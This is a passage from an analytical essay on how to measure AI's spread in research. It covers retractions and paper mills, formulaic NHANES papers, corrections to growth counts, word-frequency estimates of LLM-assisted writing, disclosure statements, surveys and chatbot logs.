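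Retractions matter much more in some narrow topics. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of all retractions that came from "AI-enhanced learning" was 297 times the topic's share of all papers, which means that publishers have retracted about 35% of its papers. Retractions at that rate would reduce the growth in the example from 400% to 225%. They also found that unusually high retraction rates often coincide with rapid growth, so a sudden boom in one narrow AI topic deserves more suspicion than a steady rise across a field.

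Retractions can also help estimate how much poor work remains undetected. The retraction rate is roughly the share of papers that deserve retraction multiplied by the share of those that publishers catch. The rate for AI papers in education implies that 2.5% of them deserve retraction if publishers catch half, or 12.3% if publishers catch one in ten.

Publishers retract papers at very different rates. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found 3.97 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. The study used a database started by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions.

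Castro-Torres and colleagues did not adjust for publisher, so the gaps they found in retraction rates may partly reflect who published the AI papers. Suppose Hindawi publishes 4% of a field's AI papers and 1% of the field's other papers. Suppose it also retracts 32 of every 1,000 papers, while other publishers retract 0.4 per 1,000, whether or not the papers involve AI. The field's retraction rate would then be 1.7 per 1,000 for AI papers and 0.7 for other papers, a slightly larger ratio than in dentistry.

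According to Retraction Watch's *Journal to retract two articles*, Wiley tested software for detecting fake papers at more than 270 journals, and it flagged 10% to 13% of about 10,000 manuscripts. A flag doesn't prove that a manuscript is fake. The manuscripts also covered all subjects, and the journals rejected many of them.

### Paper mills and special issues

Most of Hindawi's trouble came from special issues, in which a guest editor assembles papers on one theme for a journal. Paper mills, which sell fabricated or low-quality manuscripts to people who need publications, used these issues to get papers past peer review. According to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023), Hindawi retracted more papers in 2023 than all publishers combined had in any earlier year. Its total had reached 11,486 retractions by February 2026, a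 quarter of all those in Oppenlaender's study.

In one case, a professor used a former student's email account to edit special issues of two journals. The two issues contained nearly 300 articles, most of them meaningless, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023). One of the journals was *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*, which Hindawi later closed along with three others that paper mills had overrun, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*. It is often hard to tell whether guest editors were careless or complicit, and Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023) leaves the question open.

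Many of the retracted papers were about applications of AI, though the exact number is unclear. Publishers have retracted about 11,700 of the roughly 2.75 million papers from 2022 that Zhou and colleagues covered. If AI papers made up nearly 9% of the total, as Duede and colleagues found for that year, there were about 250,000 of them. Even if every retracted paper had been about AI, less than 5% of AI papers would have been retracted.

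The timing also suggests that paper mills had a limited effect on AI's share of papers, which was still rising in 2024 even though Wiley had paused Hindawi's special issues by early 2023. However, some mills may have moved to other publishers or been active at several all along. Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* reports over 1,500 retractions at a single Sage journal.

Paper mills can distort measures of spread more than they distort totals. A mill that places AI papers in journals like the *Journal of Environmental and Public Health*, the other journal in the email case, raises a field's ubiquity score even though all the papers come from one business.

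### Formulaic papers from open health data

Mass-produced papers can also use genuine data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to interview and examine about 10,000 people every two years. Its latest release has over 700 variables, which free software can download directly. Anyone can choose one variable and one disease, test whether they are associated, and write up the result. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 such papers. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

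Twenty-eight of the papers linked depression to something, from blood cadmium to poor dental health. Each reported a statistically significant association without allowing for the other tests. The more tests researchers run on the same data, the more associations they will find by chance. Suchak and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which arranges n p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position i by

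n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / i

For 28 results, the sum in brackets is 3.93. The 15th-ranked result had a p-value of 0.008, which the correction raises to 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15 = 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant. The number could be lower, because researchers may have run many more tests without publishing them.

Researchers can also try different subsets of the data until one gives a significant result. Of 14 papers on a blood measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years of NHANES data. Suchak and colleagues can't tell which authors did this deliberately, and they stress that they don't attribute any individual paper to a paper mill.

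Suchak and colleagues argue that automated analysis and AI-written text could have made such rapid production possible, but they did not test the papers for AI use, so AI's part in this growth is an inference. Most of the papers use ordinary odds ratios, so a search for AI methods would not count them as AI papers, and they would lower AI's measured prevalence. If 100 papers like these were added to the hypothetical field of 1,200 papers, 200 of them on AI, prevalence would fall from 16.7% to 15.4%.

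The 341 papers appeared in 147 journals, and the top ten journals published only 43% of them. Yet the papers followed the same formula, and 292 of the 316 published from 2021 onwards had a primary affiliation in China, compared with two of the 25 published before then.

There may be many more formulaic papers than Suchak and colleagues found, because they searched only for certain words in titles. The number of papers matching a simple PubMed search for NHANES rose from 4,926 in 2023 to 7,876 in 2024, though many of those are surely sound. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) mentions reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed the editorial process at some journals.

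### More papers on other subjects

AI can also increase the number of papers on subjects unrelated to AI, and some of them may be very good. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five submissions and required a video in which an author explains the work. Even so, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in 2026.

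Few of these papers seem to be about AI. Of the first 24 titles on the list, one is about language models, and most of the others are about subjects such as graph algorithms and quantum computing. A count of AI papers would miss nearly all of this growth. But the papers enter the overall totals even if the conference rejects them, because STOC requires authors to post every submission on arXiv.

Prevalence could therefore fall as AI becomes more useful. If AI doubled the number of non-AI papers in the invented field from 1,000 to 2,000 and the number of AI papers stayed at 200, prevalence would drop from 16.7% to 9.1%. Prevalence can rise instead where AI is both the tool and the subject of research. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027, and any that AI helped to produce would add to the count of AI papers.

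Other fields may not follow STOC. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found substantial growth in economics working papers, but a less dramatic change in submissions to conferences and journals, even though many economists now write with AI. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv has decided to cap submissions per person, which may slow growth in preprints whatever happens to research itself.

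### Correcting the count

To correct growth for inflated output, an analyst needs to know what share of AI papers to discard in each year. If the number of AI papers goes from A₁ to A₂, and the shares to discard are b₁ and b₂, then

corrected growth ratio = A₂(1 − b₂) / (A₁(1 − b₁))

Suppose the number of AI papers rises from 100 to 500, and 2% of the earlier papers and 20% of the later ones are worthless. The number of useful papers still rises from 98 to 400, which is growth by a factor of about 4.1 instead of 5.

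The analyst could first remove the retracted papers listed in the Retraction Watch database. But investigations take years, so this step alone would remove too few recent papers and exaggerate the latest growth. Searches like the one by Suchak and colleagues can find formulaic papers on other open datasets, if someone reads the results. To estimate how much poor work remains, experts could assess a random sample of papers from each year without knowing when they were published.

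An analyst who removes worthless AI papers should also remove worthless non-AI papers before calculating prevalence. Suppose 15% of the invented field's 200 AI papers and 10% of its 1,000 other papers are worthless. Removing both groups leaves 170 AI papers out of 1,070, so prevalence falls from 16.7% to 15.9%. Removing only the worthless AI papers would lower it to 14.5%.

No study appears to have corrected the growth of AI research in this way. Castro-Torres and colleagues recorded retractions but didn't report growth without the retracted papers. The best available substitute is growth in selective journals, where paper mills should have less success. In the 145 journals that Yu and colleagues studied, AI's share of articles rose twelvefold in a decade, which is hard to attribute to mass-produced papers. But those journals cover only the natural and health sciences, so they can't show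 how much of the growth is genuine in education, which has a much higher retraction rate.

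## AI use that publication records miss

Researchers can use a chatbot to fix a bug in analysis code or tidy the English of a discussion section without AI being part of the paper's method. If the analysis is a logistic regression, the abstract will mention logistic regression, even if a chatbot wrote the code. Even when AI tools are part of the method, researchers can stop mentioning them in abstracts once they become routine, as happened long ago with statistics packages.

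Castro-Torres and colleagues found the opposite trend for AI methods in *PLOS ONE*, where abstracts have been catching up with full texts. Because they counted only methods, AI help with reading, writing and code would be missing from both counts. That help has grown quickly since the release of ChatGPT, and researchers have looked for it in the wording of papers, authors' own statements, surveys and the logs of chatbot companies.

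### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, favour certain words. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) searched 1.19 million English-language papers for 379 such marker words, from "delves" to ordinary ones like "these" and "potential". The papers dated from 2017 to 2025 and came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

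To estimate how common a word would have been without LLMs, they fitted a straight line to the share of abstracts that contained it at least once from 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to 2025. For "these", the line predicted 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but the actual share was 50%. If the prediction is right, LLMs must have helped with at least 17% of abstracts.

The true share could be much higher, because many of the assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and others still don't contain it. Let h be the share of papers expected to contain the word without LLMs, m the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain it, and b the share of all papers that are LLM-assisted. The observed share q is then

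q = (1 − b)h + bm

which gives

b = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of b, which for "these" is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues turned this lower bound into an estimate by searching for many words at once. An LLM-assisted paper may well lack "these", but it will rarely lack every word on a long list, so m is close to 1. But the list can't be too long, or nearly every paper would contain one of its words even without LLMs. The researchers tried lists of different lengths, excluded those with large standard errors, and kept the one that gave the highest bound.

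Suppose that without LLMs, 20% of papers would have contained none of the listed words, but only 5% actually do. Three-quarters of the papers that would have lacked the words now have them, so the method estimates that 75% of all papers are LLM-assisted.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | 255-word passages, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
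| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

The 89% covers papers with signs of LLM help anywhere in the text, typically about 5,000 words. For random 255-word passages, the estimate is only 40%, though it may be too low because short passages have less room for marker words. The method also can't show how much an LLM contributed. Andrew Gray of University College London notes in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) that detection tools can't distinguish text an LLM wrote from text where it only corrected the grammar.

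### Why the estimate for 2024 more than doubled

Kobak, González-Márquez and two other colleagues had earlier estimated that LLMs helped with at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed. The new method gives 31% for that year. The earlier figure was the gap between observed and expected frequencies, q − h, which equals b × (m − h), so it equals the true share, b, only if every assisted abstract contains a marker word and no other abstract does.

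Suppose that 31% of abstracts are LLM-assisted, and that 85% of those contain a marker word but 40% would have contained one without an LLM. The gap is then 0.31 × (0.85 − 0.40), or about 14 percentage points. The choice of papers may also explain some of the difference between the two published figures, because the new study covered only open-access papers with the standard sections.

An advantage of the simple gap is that it remains a lower bound even if LLM users write differently from other people. The new method assumes that, without LLMs, their papers would have contained the marker words as often as everyone else's. That is doubtful, because researchers who are not native English speakers use LLMs more and used these words less before LLMs.

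As an extreme case, suppose that half of all papers are LLM-assisted. Without that help, 60% of them would have contained a marker word, as would 90% of the other half, so the expected share is 75%. If every assisted paper now contains one, the observed share is 95%. The new method then estimates the assisted share as (95 − 75)/(100 − 75), or 80%, although the true share is 50%. The simple gap between the observed and expected shares is 20 points, which is far too low but still a valid lower bound.

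The country figures suggest that the real bias is smaller. Using one fixed word list for 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 37% for countries with mostly native English speakers, 72% for other countries and 68% for all papers together. Weighting the two groups by their numbers of papers gives an average of only about 61%, compared with the 68% estimate. The weights are rough because they cover all years and a fifth of the papers have no recorded country. The team's method recovered the true share in simulated papers to within two percentage points, but the simulation gave all authors the same vocabulary, so this test couldn't have revealed the problem.

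The estimate also depends on the straight line. People may pick up LLM vocabulary from what they read, or avoid words known as signs of LLM use. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) discusses a preprint that found LLM assistance in more than half of recent astronomy papers. According to the preprint, "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it", since nobody can observe how scientists would have written without LLMs.

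Differences between fields within one study are probably more reliable than its estimate for any one field. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by September 2024 LLMs had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers. The method compares papers with LLM-generated text, so the results depend on the prompts used to generate that text. Two studies of this kind put the LLM-modified share of computer science abstracts in early 2024 at 18% and 35%.

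Estimates are lower when they count only papers that read as machine-written. unslop (2026), which offers an AI-text detector, flagged about a third of new arXiv papers as machine-written. It set the detector to flag only 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT. At that setting the detector catches 85% of AI-written academic text, so the true share would be nearer 39%. Many papers that an LLM only polished would presumably not be flagged.

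LLM editing may also affect measures of subject matter based on abstracts. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers containing a marker word rose from 79% to 95% in countries where most people are not native English speakers, and from 92% to 96% elsewhere. If embeddings reflect some of this convergence in style, recent papers will look more alike than their subjects are.

### What authors acknowledge

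Authors can explain what they used AI for, which word counts can't show, but many don't mention using it. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using LLMs, and nearly the same share acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

LLMs are probably much more widely used than those tools. Authors have more reason to name a specialised model, because its predictions are usually part of the results and readers need to know where they came from. If 17% of papers acknowledged each kind of tool, but authors acknowledged nine in ten uses of specialised tools and only one in four uses of LLMs, then about 19% of papers would have used specialised tools and 68% would have used LLMs.

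The share of math preprints on arXiv that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. More mathematicians may have started using AI during those months, or more of those who already used it may have started to say so.

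In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) manually checked 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory during one week of September 2026.

| Statement in the preprint | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI use | 6 | 3.9% |
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

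If the statements are accurate, AI helped with the mathematics in at least 35% of these papers and at most 91%, depending on how many of the 85 papers without a statement also used it this way. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low. The statements usually appear at the end of the introduction or in a separate section, so a search of abstracts would miss them.

Disclosure is much rarer in some other collections of papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), researchers at Peking University found that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed using AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on it. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) gives disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% for authors submitting to the JAMA Network and BMJ medical journals. These rates are well below the share of biomedical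 papers with LLM vocabulary, even allowing for the different periods and journals.

Some authors don't mention using AI because they don't have to. De Bie notes that language editing often doesn't require a disclosure statement. Others leave it out because they worry about their reputation. *The Disclosure Tax*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes mathematicians who use AI daily and recommend it to colleagues, but hesitate to mention it in a paper in case people judge them.

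New rules could raise disclosure rates even if AI use doesn't change. Springer told the board of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Trattner (2026) points out in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it influenced, so a statement may still leave out the most important information.

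### Surveys and lists of specialised models

Surveys can cover AI use that doesn't show up in papers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and academic partners, surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week on average.

With 600 answers, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Who chooses to answer could matter more. If a third of all scientists used AI daily, and they were twice as likely as the rest to complete a survey about AI, they would make up half of the respondents.

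*AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* describes a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions. About 44% always or almost always used AI to gather information, and about 45% to polish or edit papers, but only 23.5% did so for peer review. General chatbots made up 76% of the tools respondents named, and specialised literature-search tools less than 6%.

The article also cites a publisher's survey of about 5,000 researchers from early 2025, in which life scientists were the most cautious about AI and computer scientists the most enthusiastic. Yet by the end of that year, most biomedical papers showed signs of LLM help, so greater caution evidently didn't keep many life scientists from using LLMs.

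Codreanu and colleagues also compiled a list of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, for tasks such as predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather. The models cover many disciplines, and other papers cite them heavily. But the length of the list doesn't measure how many scientists use the models. Ten rival models might share a handful of users, while thousands of laboratories use AlphaFold. Citations are a little more informative about use, though some come from review articles or from developers comparing their own models with earlier ones.

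Scientists in the survey reported using specialised models about as much as coding assistants, which suggests that the models have many users. Scientists use these models to make predictions, generate data and classify things in their own field, and LLMs for general analysis, coding and writing. A scientist could use both in one project, but the abstract would probably mention only the specialised model.

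### Chatbot logs

Logs record what people typed, so they avoid errors of memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in OpenAI's ChatGPT plan for researchers. The research messages numbered over 580,000, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%.

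These figures are averages over scientists, not shares of all messages. If one scientist sends 1,000 messages about code and another sends ten about writing, the average share for writing is 50%, but writing makes up only about 1% of all messages. The averages describe a typical user better, but they give the second scientist's ten messages as much weight as the first scientist's 1,000.

About two-thirds of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. In about 36% of such messages, scientists asked for help with an idea they already had, and in 23% they asked ChatGPT to propose research questions. A question that began in a chat could lead to an ordinary experiment and a paper with no mention of AI.

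The logs can't be used to estimate how common AI use is among scientists, because everyone in the sample had signed up for the tool. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, notes that the participants were already interested in AI. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages by activity and nobody read them, so the researchers couldn't check the software's labels by hand. The study compares seven fields, all in the natural sciences, mathematics, computing or engineering, so it can't show how historians or sociologists use ChatGPT.

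Codreanu and colleagues, by contrast, first had to identify the scientific interactions among their 15 million with Gemini, Google's chatbot. They removed non-work and educational interactions, kept occupations in which research is common, and then applied a classifier for science. Even a low rate of false positives can distort the sample when scientific interactions are rare. If 1% of interactions were scientific, a classifier that found 90% of them but also accepted 1% of the rest would produce a sample that was more than half unscientific. Filtering by occupation first should reduce this error.

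Both companies sell the tools they studied. Liao is a paid contractor at OpenAI, where Shan and Chatterji also work, and the company announced free access for 200,000 researchers on the day it released the findings, according to its *Science* news page. This commercial interest is more of a concern for estimates of benefits than for a breakdown of messages by activity. OpenAI surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that AI made them nearly twice as fast, but about 45% said they spent time checking or correcting its answers. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts these estimates and points out that people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity poorly.

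### Widespread use, few AI methods

The four kinds of evidence have different denominators, and their errors run in different directions.

| Evidence | Result | What counts as use | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (Holzwarth and colleagues) | 89% of biomedical papers, December 2025 | Any LLM help with the text | Too high if LLM users' own vocabulary differs; misses reading and coding |
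| Acknowledgements (Abrishami) | 17% of biology preprints | LLM use that authors mention | Too low |
| Survey (Codreanu and colleagues) | Nearly half of scientists | Daily use of any AI | Too high if keen users answer more often |
| Logs (Liao and colleagues) | 55% of the average scientist's messages | Reading and writing with ChatGPT | Covers only users, so gives no prevalence |

These results are consistent with the low prevalence of AI as a research method. In 2024, Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 3.8% of health science works and 4.4% of life science works that reported a method. In the same year, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of biomedical papers were LLM-assisted. At these rates, about 40 of every 1,000 papers would report an AI method in the abstract, and 520 would have LLM help in the text. Even if all 40 were among the 520, the other 480 would have used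 an LLM for the writing but reported no AI method.

Counting AI methods that abstracts omit would narrow the gap but not close it. In *PLOS ONE* papers from these fields, AI methods appeared three to four times as often in full texts as in abstracts. If that ratio held for the 1,000 papers, AI methods would appear in perhaps 120 to 180 of them, still far fewer than 520.

Scientists may use AI often even when few papers use AI methods. Even if nearly all of them use it to help with writing, it may not have changed how they test their ideas. A cardiologist can run the same kind of clinical trial as ten years ago and have a chatbot polish the report. The cardiologist would probably keep using the chatbot even if medical journals stopped publishing papers on neural networks.

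The line between writing and research is less clear in mathematics, where the written argument is the research. When a mathematician uses a chatbot to find a proof, AI has done some of the work that the paper reports, even if the theorem has nothing to do with AI. De Bie found such help in at least a third of the preprints in two areas of pure mathematics. A search of abstracts for AI papers would miss most of those preprints, as well as most of the submissions behind the recent growth at STOC.
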